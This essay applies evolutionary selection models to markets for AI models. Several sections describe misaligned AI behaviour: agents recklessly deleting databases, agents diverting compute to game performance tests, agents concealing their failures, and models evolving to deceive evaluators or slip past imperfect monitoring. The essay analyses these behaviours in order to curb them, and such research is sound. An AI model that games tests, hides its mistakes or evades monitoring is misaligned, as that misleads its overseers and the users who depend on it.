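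If the developer really has removed the disposition, though, customers are right to come back, and their return increases the market share of a model lineage whose developer is careful.

### Developers as breeders

Retraining belongs to the transmission term and is the basis of the best-known objection to evolutionary arguments about AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that the conditions are too weak to predict much. Dogs also meet them, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. Blind selection in the wild, by contrast, tends to favour selfishness. AI models are domesticated in the same sense as dogs, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw.

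Boudry and Friederich add that developers change models in large, planned steps and borrow ideas from one another, so model lineages merge and selection among them weakens somewhat. They are mainly answering Hendrycks's prediction of selfish, power-seeking AI, but their objection applies equally to recklessness. If developers can see that a model deletes databases, they can train it not to, and then it hardly matters how slowly customers leave.

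In the eight-lineage market, retraining one of the four carriers achieves as much in one quarter as customers achieve in more than 12 years at a = 0.6.

AI may make such repairs cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

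However, someone had identified each failure in that study and found a way to measure it before the agents began. A developer that thinks a deleted database was the user's fault has no reason to do that work.

Boudry and Friederich's own examples support this. They argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, because flying and nuclear power both became safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy, which is a very large c in the terms used here. But Boudry and Friederich also note that airlines investigate every accident thoroughly and that engineers understand how aircraft and reactors fail, which are the conditions for accurate attribution. They acknowledge that AI systems are far more opaque, and compare AI developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes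 produced poisonous potatoes.

### Traits that training selects by accident

Training can also spread a disposition that nobody asked for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They derive a Price equation for this process, but the members of the population are possible pairs of a prompt and an answer, rather than model lineages. If ω is the factor by which one training step changes a pair's probability, and s measures a trait of the pair, then the average trait changes by

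Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

The equation doesn't divide by mean fitness because ω always averages 1. The second term is zero for any trait that can be judged from the answer alone, such as flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. All of the change then comes from the covariance. A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in rewarded answers, even if it didn't cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In the market's Price equation, this whole process is part of Δz for a single lineage, so selection during training contributes to the transmission term.

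In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person", which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 training steps, they tested every model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

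| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 each |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The control models learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the questions correctly when no suggestion was present. Adding up the covariances step by step predicted the final change in suggestibility to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion completely determines the answer.

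The threshold makes sense because, with four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time contains no information, while one that is right half the time beats guessing. But following suggestions was therefore itself a way to earn reward, so the experiment is as much about a shortcut as about a trait that happened to accompany rewarded behavior. A second experiment, which tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during training on word problems, is less affected by this problem. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, while those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. The equation predicted the changes from step to step with a correlation of 0.98.

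A coding agent could become reckless in the same way. If agents that never stop to ask permission finish more tasks, rewarding finished tasks will make such agents more common, even though no developer wanted a reckless one. Hitchhiking would then be one source of m, the rate at which careful lineages acquire the disposition.

The domestication analogy raises the same concern, because selecting for one trait can change others. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. Scoring the trait again requires somebody to know what to look for, so they recommend checking for unwanted traits throughout training, not only at the end.

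### How much developers can trace for themselves

A developer can find a fault in its model without public blame. It may hold the full record of what the model did, while customers have only a news story. If it finds the cause of a failure that everyone else put down to bad luck and quietly retrains the model, the disposition declines even if the public attributes no failures to it. This is the best reason to think that market selection matters less than the earlier sections imply.

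How much repair helps depends on how many failures the developer traces. If each carrier fails in 10% of quarters and half of attempted repairs succeed, a developer that traces half of the failures repairs 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of carriers per quarter. When market selection is at its break-even point, the carriers' share settles at m/(m + g), where g is this repair rate, because repairs and new cases then balance.

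| Share of failures the developer traces | Carriers repaired per quarter | Long-run share if m = 0.001 | If m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 17% | 67% |

Good tracing keeps a harmful disposition rare if training seldom creates it. But if training creates it often, models with the disposition still do a fifth of all AI work even when a developer traces 80% of failures.

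The 80% figure is optimistic for many models. Even Anthropic, with complete logs, missed one of its four most serious incidents on its first search. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually sees no logs, because the model runs on other people's computers. When a model works inside another company's tool, the model's developer may see the request to delete a database without learning that the database mattered.

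Tracing a fault also doesn't guarantee a repair. The self-driving company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, which shows that one decision can quickly change an entire lineage. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues, who describe both cases, attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies publicly reported responses from 9,705 incident entries, which should make it easier to see when companies act. But a company's announcement of a fix is weak evidence that the disposition is gone, and only testing the new version can establish whether it is.

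### Market discipline without blame

Markets could restrain AI agents even if nobody traced any failures. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses an economic model to describe how prices might do this. In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent splits between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

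After the agents have chosen, the firms hire workers. Then, with probability q, a disaster destroys part of the whole economy's output. The more capacity that agents divert in total, the higher q is. If a fraction ρ of output survives the disaster, the expected share of profit that a firm keeps is

1 − q + ρq.

An agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as this share of the expected profit that unit would otherwise have added.

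When agents everywhere divert more of their capacity, firms have less useful AI work for employees to build on, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. For example, suppose output rises with the square root of useful AI work and the number of workers is fixed. If agents divert 36% of their capacity, useful work falls to 64% of its maximum, and the value of an extra unit of useful work rises by 25%.

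The risk of disaster has the opposite effect. With a 20% chance of losing half of all output, firms expect to keep only 90% of their profits, while the agent's test score keeps its full value. Useful work becomes less attractive, agents divert more, and the risk grows further. The economy can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot, whereas it would have only one if q were fixed.

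The wage effect works even if nobody identifies a culprit, but only on agents that already care about profit. Pinter also holds the agents' goals fixed and makes all firms identical, so no kind of agent outcompetes another. The disaster resembles a failure that people blame on AI as a whole, because every firm loses the same fraction of its income whether or not its own agent diverted anything. Even though the loss is shared equally, it does harm in Pinter's model because it reduces the reward for useful work but not the reward for diversion.

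Owners who take the risk of disaster as given also tend to install too much AI capacity, because each ignores the extra risk its own agent creates for the others and how that risk affects other agents' behaviour. In Pinter's simplest economy, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. The result can reverse when there are two industries. In one numerical example, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, which raises software prices, and the agents in software firms divert less.

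To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their pessimistic scenarios imply much greater losses. AI models' answers about how much AI agents misbehave are weak evidence, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

In an extended version of the model, owners can pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity. If all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, but wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. Spending more on verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off, but a small shift of money from new AI capacity to verification can if firms make it together.

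## Would better attribution always strengthen selection?

New evidence can weaken selection in two ways, even if individual judgements about blame become more accurate. It changes how customers react to failures that it doesn't cover, and it usually makes some models easier to trace than others. In the formula b − aλc, raising the attribution rate *a* always slows the growth of carriers, but the formula omits both effects because it treats *a* as a single number that can rise while customers behave as before.

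### Ways to raise the attribution rate

The main ways to raise *a* address different reasons why blame misses the responsible model.

| Measure | Errors it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | Failures that nobody notices or that people put down to bad luck |
| Agent identifiers | Blame that stops at the operator or lands on the wrong model |
| Incident reporting | Failures that only one company knows about |
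| Rerunning a failure | Disputes about what caused it |
| Liability rules on disclosure and proof | Evidence that a developer holds and victims can't see |

An activity log records an agent's commands and their results, while an agent identifier is a label on the agent's requests that names the model and the business running it. In the PocketOS case, an identifier would have let the cloud provider, Railway, see immediately which model had sent the deletion request. With labelled requests, a provider could also count deletions by model across thousands of customers, which no single customer can do.

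Identifiers alone may not be enough. For a reckless act by a model inside another company's tool, the earlier estimate was *a* = 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.39 = 0.23. If identifiers always revealed the model, the middle factor would rise to 1 and *a* to 0.35, short of the 0.4 needed in the running example. But the tool's maker would still receive about 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41 of the penalties, so *a* would reach 0.4 with a pass-through of 0.12, rather than the 0.34 required without identifiers.

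*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that one system rarely serves both to help companies learn from accidents and to hold them accountable, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. The two goals correspond to different terms of the Price equation. A confidential report that helps developers repair their models affects the transmission term, whereas a public report that drives customers away raises *a*.

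Incident reporting can become fairly complete. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. The agency runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, from pilots to technicians. But a pilot can usually recognise a bird strike, while a company that has lost data may not realise that an AI agent was involved. Independent databases of AI incidents also depend mostly on civil society for reports and often lack the details needed to explain a failure.

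Even a complete log isn't enough to establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They propose freezing a copy of the system partway through a task, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. For example, if an agent deleted files in the original run but doesn't delete them after investigators remove an earlier error message, that message helped cause the deletion.

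They also cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repository started in a clean state, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures, so a customer who looked only at the last step would often have misidentified the cause.

This proposal traces a failure to an agent's history, not to its developer or operator. To compare suppliers, investigators could keep the history and replace the model. In the dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro, they could run the same task once with tighter access controls and once with a more cautious agent. If each change alone prevented the outage, the explanation that blames the access controls and the one that blames the agent would both be partly right.

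Reruns can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The researchers used a fixed script instead of an AI model, and the outcome of the task never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Exact reruns may be impossible for models that run on a developer's own servers.

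Courts can give victims access to evidence they would not otherwise see. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

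These rules would not have helped PocketOS, since only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence that a company has, which gives a careless developer a reason to keep fewer records. Compensation, like a fine, affects a model's share only indirectly.

### What happened when food poisoning became easier to trace

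American public health laboratories have made one kind of harm much easier to attribute. Bacteria from people who ate the same contaminated food usually have matching DNA, but laboratories once used different methods and could not compare their results. *PulseNet* (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001) describes the network that solved this problem. The network began in 1996 with ten laboratories testing for one pathogen, *E. coli* O157:H7, and by 2001 it included laboratories in 46 states.

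PulseNet's laboratories use a standard procedure to turn a sample's DNA into a pattern of bands, called a fingerprint. A shared database alerts them when two or more laboratories submit matching fingerprints. This can reveal that scattered cases, which each look like bad luck, belong to one outbreak. In 1996, for example, investigators traced infections in four states and a Canadian province to unpasteurised apple juice. Seventy people had fallen ill and one had died. The fingerprints confirmed that the patients and the juice had the same strain, and the producer's juice was quickly taken off the shelves.

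In 2016, Robert Scharff, Craig Hedberg and colleagues estimated how many illnesses PulseNet prevents by comparing states' illness rates between 1994 and 2009. They could do this because states had joined the network at different times and submitted different amounts of data. According to Ohio State's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*, they found that it prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year. It costs $7.3 million a year and saves $507 million in medical bills and lost productivity. Healio (2016) gives the breakdown for 2009 as at least 266,522 *Salmonella* infections, 9,489 *E. coli* infections and 56 *Listeria* infections.

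Faster recalls alone prevented about 17,000 *Salmonella* and 2,800 *E. coli* infections a year, according to a second calculation. The *Salmonella* figure is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3,750 to 33,021. Together, the two figures equal only about 7% of the main estimate. Scharff thinks most of the benefit came from companies that improved their practices because they feared lawsuits, lost sales and public scrutiny.

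If so, PulseNet worked mainly through what the Price equation calls transmission, meaning that producers stayed in the market and became safer. That may also be the most realistic hope for AI developers. But the study could not separate improvements on farms and in factories from better decisions by governments and consumers. States that used PulseNet more may also have been improving food safety in other ways.

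The benefit of better tracing also depends on how widely laboratories use it. They have since begun to sequence the bacteria's whole genome, which distinguishes strains more precisely. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* estimates that by 2019 sequencing prevented about 13% of illnesses from *Listeria*, the most heavily sequenced pathogen, but only 1.5% of those from *Salmonella*.

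The available fingerprinting methods also could not reliably tell apart strains of one common type, *Salmonella* Enteritidis, because they were so similar. AI models built from the same base model could be similarly hard to distinguish. Unlike bacteria, some of the people responsible for AI failures can also forge identifying evidence or change their behaviour when tests improve.

### Deterrence when attackers can hide behind one another

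*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) examines what happens when culprits can react. Its model is mainly about cyberwarfare. At most one of several possible attackers gets a chance to strike, and it strikes if the gain exceeds the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives an imperfect signal of whether it was attacked and by whom, and retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of hitting the culprit outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent party.

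If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less after an unclear attack. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. An attacker can hide behind a more suspicious country. For example, American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

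In this model, four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence:

- The defender detects more attacks and correctly identifies everyone behind the newly detected ones.
- It raises fewer false alarms.
- It misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong attacker.
- It detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify the attacker stays the same.

Other improvements in attribution can backfire. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks but never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%.

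Iran then learns to detect the missing third, but those attacks look Saudi. Evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is no longer strong enough for Iran to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This also weakens the evidence against Israel, because some attacks that look Israeli are really Saudi. Eventually Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity.

Their other example has only one attacker. The United States sees a suspicious signal after 75% of North Korean attacks, and 25% of the time when there was no attack. It retaliates only if an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. If North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities, the two are equally likely after a suspicious signal, since 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25. This is the equilibrium, because attacking more often would make retaliation certain.

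Now the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks that produce a suspicious signal. Attacks with the code are certain to bring retaliation. But a suspicious signal without the code is more likely to be a false alarm than before, so North Korea can attack more often before such a signal justifies a response. The new balance is 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.67 × 0.25, so better evidence has raised North Korea's attack rate from 25% to 33%.

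Both examples assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender who improved its evidence in secret could only gain.

### What carries over to AI models

A lineage of AI models doesn't choose whether to have a harmful disposition, so the attackers' half of the model doesn't describe it. That half describes developers better, because they decide how much to spend on removing the disposition and may spend less if a rival with a worse reputation will attract most of the suspicion. Their spending affects selection only through the transmission term.

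The defender's half of the argument applies more directly, because customers also have to decide how sure to be before penalising a model. Better evidence can therefore weaken selection even if no developer reacts to it.

Suppose the disposition causes 60% of the bad outcomes customers see, and ordinary accidents, which affect every lineage equally, cause the rest. Customers cannot tell the two apart. They impose the usual penalty, c = 0.5, whenever the model is more likely than not to be at fault, so they penalise every bad outcome and the attribution rate is 1. The penalties for ordinary accidents cancel out across lineages, and the net effect on carriers is −0.03.

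New logs then prove that the model was at fault in 40% of the failures caused by the disposition. Among the remaining bad outcomes, the chance that the disposition was responsible falls to

(0.6 × 0.6)/(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.47.

Customers now give the model the benefit of the doubt in all of these cases and penalise only the proven failures, so *a* falls from 1 to 0.4. This is fairer to careful models, but selection stops and the disposition no longer declines.

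This result depends on customers having a threshold. If they instead reduced their use of a model in proportion to the chance that it was at fault, the same logs would strengthen selection. The average reaction to a failure caused by the disposition would rise from 0.6 to 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.47) = 0.68 of the full penalty.

Customers with a threshold could avoid the problem by committing in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that commitment always improves deterrence, although the best policy may involve less retaliation after some ambiguous signals. A large company could announce that it will drop any agent that might have deleted a database, unless the logs show that it did not. In the example, this would keep *a* close to 1, but the company would abandon some models that had done nothing wrong, and it might not want to keep its promise when the time came.

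In markets too, detecting more failures can be dangerous if customers can't reliably tell which model caused them and blame careful models. But blaming the wrong model isn't always worse than missing the failure, because the blame still counts against the harmful disposition if that model also has it. This differs from Baliga and colleagues' analysis, where misidentification is always worse than non-detection.

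They also show that giving the defender a less destructive weapon can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use it in place of a stronger one. After an unclear failure, a customer who can restrict an agent's permissions has less reason to stop using the model. The restriction directly prevents some harm, but it also reduces the penalty for the failure.

Identifiers could be forged. In the model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. Similarly, a dishonest operator could label its agent's requests with the name of an AI model that people already distrust. Identifiers that are easy to forge may therefore cause the misidentification they are meant to prevent.

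### Selection for failures that are hard to trace

Better attribution is unlikely to reach every model equally. One developer may keep detailed logs, while another publishes its model's weights and never sees what users do with them. Let aᵢ be the attribution rate for carrier i, and let all carriers have the same b, λ and c. The fitness of carrier i is then

wᵢ = 1 + b − aᵢλc.

The Price equation can follow any trait, including the attribution rate itself. Among carriers, the constant 1 + b drops out of the covariance, which leaves

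Cov(w, a) = −λc Cov(a, a) = −λc Var(a).

A variance cannot be negative, so whenever carriers differ in how easily people trace their failures, selection lowers their average attribution rate, even if nobody intends it. An agent that reports its own mistakes clearly will attract more blame than one that stays silent, and customers will gradually move their work to the silent one.

Suppose half of the carriers' use has an attribution rate of 0.8 and half has a rate of 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so the covariance is −0.05 × 0.04 = −0.002 per quarter. Dividing by the carriers' mean fitness, 0.99, barely changes this, so the average attribution rate falls from 0.6 to about 0.598 in the first quarter.

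This decline is slow but eventually changes the outcome. Easily traced carriers have fitness 0.98, while hard-to-trace carriers have fitness 1, the same as careful lineages. The next table compares this market with one in which every carrier has a rate of 0.6. Carriers start with half of all use, and fitnesses stay constant.

| Time | Carriers' share if all have a = 0.6 | Carriers' share if half have 0.8 and half 0.4 | Average a among carriers in the mixed market |
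|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 years | 45% | 45% | 0.56 |
| 20 years | 31% | 37% | 0.47 |
| 50 years | 12% | 34% | 0.41 |

In the mixed market, the carriers' share never falls below a third, because selection removes the easily traced carriers but doesn't act on the rest. If the two rates are 0.9 and 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the hard-to-trace carriers now grow faster than careful models. The carriers' total share falls to about 44% over the first 13 years, then rises, passing 50% again after about 34 years. Anyone who measured selection during the first decade would conclude that the market was working.

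The lowest attribution rate therefore matters more in the long run than the average. In the market with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, raising the higher rate to 1 or the lower one to 0.6 would initially raise the average by the same amount, but only the second change would make the disposition die out. So requiring every developer to meet a minimum logging standard may achieve more than excellent logging by a few volunteers.

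This assumes that successors inherit whatever makes failures hard to trace. Logging practices and a policy of publishing weights could easily persist, but a developer can change them in a day. Nobody has measured attribution rates for individual lineages, so the size of the effect in real markets is unknown.

Careful models may be under the opposite pressure. If customers sometimes blame them for ordinary accidents, good logs can show that they were not at fault. Suppose a careful lineage has an accident in 10% of quarters, and customers wrongly blame it for a fifth of those accidents unless logs show otherwise. Keeping logs then adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 to its quarterly fitness. If careful models generally kept logs and reckless ones did not, customers could treat missing logs as a warning sign.

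### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Evolution also favours concealment in Harris's model of self-designing AI systems. The model assumes that fitness is bounded and is the sum of capability and deception, and that every system has some chance of starting a line of unchanging copies. Systems inherit capability and deception separately, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. The model also assumes that systems don't communicate or adapt to one another, and that humans don't change how they evaluate them.

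The unchanging copies preserve the fitness a line has already reached. Without them, fitness might not rise at all, since a system could design worse successors in every generation. If capability can contribute at most 0.9 to fitness and deception at most 0.3, the population's average fitness can approach its limit of 1.2 only if both contributions approach their maximum.

A carrier's fitness in the market can be split in a similar way:

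1 + b − aλc = (1 + b − λc) + (1 − a)λc.

The last term is what the carrier gains because people don't trace its failures to it. It plays the same role as deception in Harris's model, and in the running example it can add as much as 0.05. But the two parts are independent only among carriers, because a careful lineage gains nothing from being hard to trace if it has no failures.

Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This could remove the selection pressure to deceive people, although systems might still evolve to exploit weaknesses in the tests. This remedy is less applicable to markets, because customers' judgement of a product determines its market share.

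### Small deviations that monitoring misses

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about imperfect transparency. In its model economy, competitive firms use machines to produce consumption goods and more machines. Each machine's software fixes the number of copies, h, that it makes before it turns to consumption goods. A machine with h = 1 only replaces itself, which is efficient. One with a higher h leaves less for people but spreads faster if it gets the same amount of electricity. Machines copy their own software onto each new machine, with occasional errors.

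If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the market can keep the efficient machines. Machines that make too many copies sell at low prices, so firms give them less electricity and they stop spreading. If buyers can't see the software at all, then in the only stable outcome machines produce only more machines and people have nothing to consume.

The main result covers the case in between, where buyers see a signal equal to the number of copies a machine's producer made plus a random error of limited size. In the worst case for a machine that makes too many copies, the market destroys all its copies whenever the signal falls outside the normal range. Its growth factor is then at least h times the chance of a normal-looking signal. The next table shows an example in which the error never exceeds 0.1 and becomes steadily less likely as it approaches that limit.

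| Copies made, h | Chance of an abnormal signal | Minimum growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

A machine that makes 1% too many copies spreads despite the harsh treatment. More accurate monitoring makes the successful deviations smaller but can't eliminate them, because halving a small deviation halves its benefit but, in this example, cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. Ely and Szentes conclude that any imperfection in monitoring destabilises the efficient outcome, and that the only stable outcome leaves people with no consumption.

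The proof requires errors to become vanishingly rare as they approach the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would give an abnormal signal 5% of the time. Its minimum growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96, so we could no longer conclude that it spreads. A machine's price also depends only on the signal from when it was made. Buyers who kept records over many generations could average out the errors and notice a 1% deviation.

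The concern about small deviations still applies to AI models, because real recklessness comes in degrees. Let r measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the private advantage is br, but that the expected penalty is aλcr², because slightly reckless models cause few failures that anyone traces. Fitness is then highest at

r = b/(2aλc),

which is 0.33 when a = 0.6 and 0.2 when a = 1. Better attribution makes the most successful models less reckless, but even at a = 1 a completely careful model loses share to a slightly reckless one.
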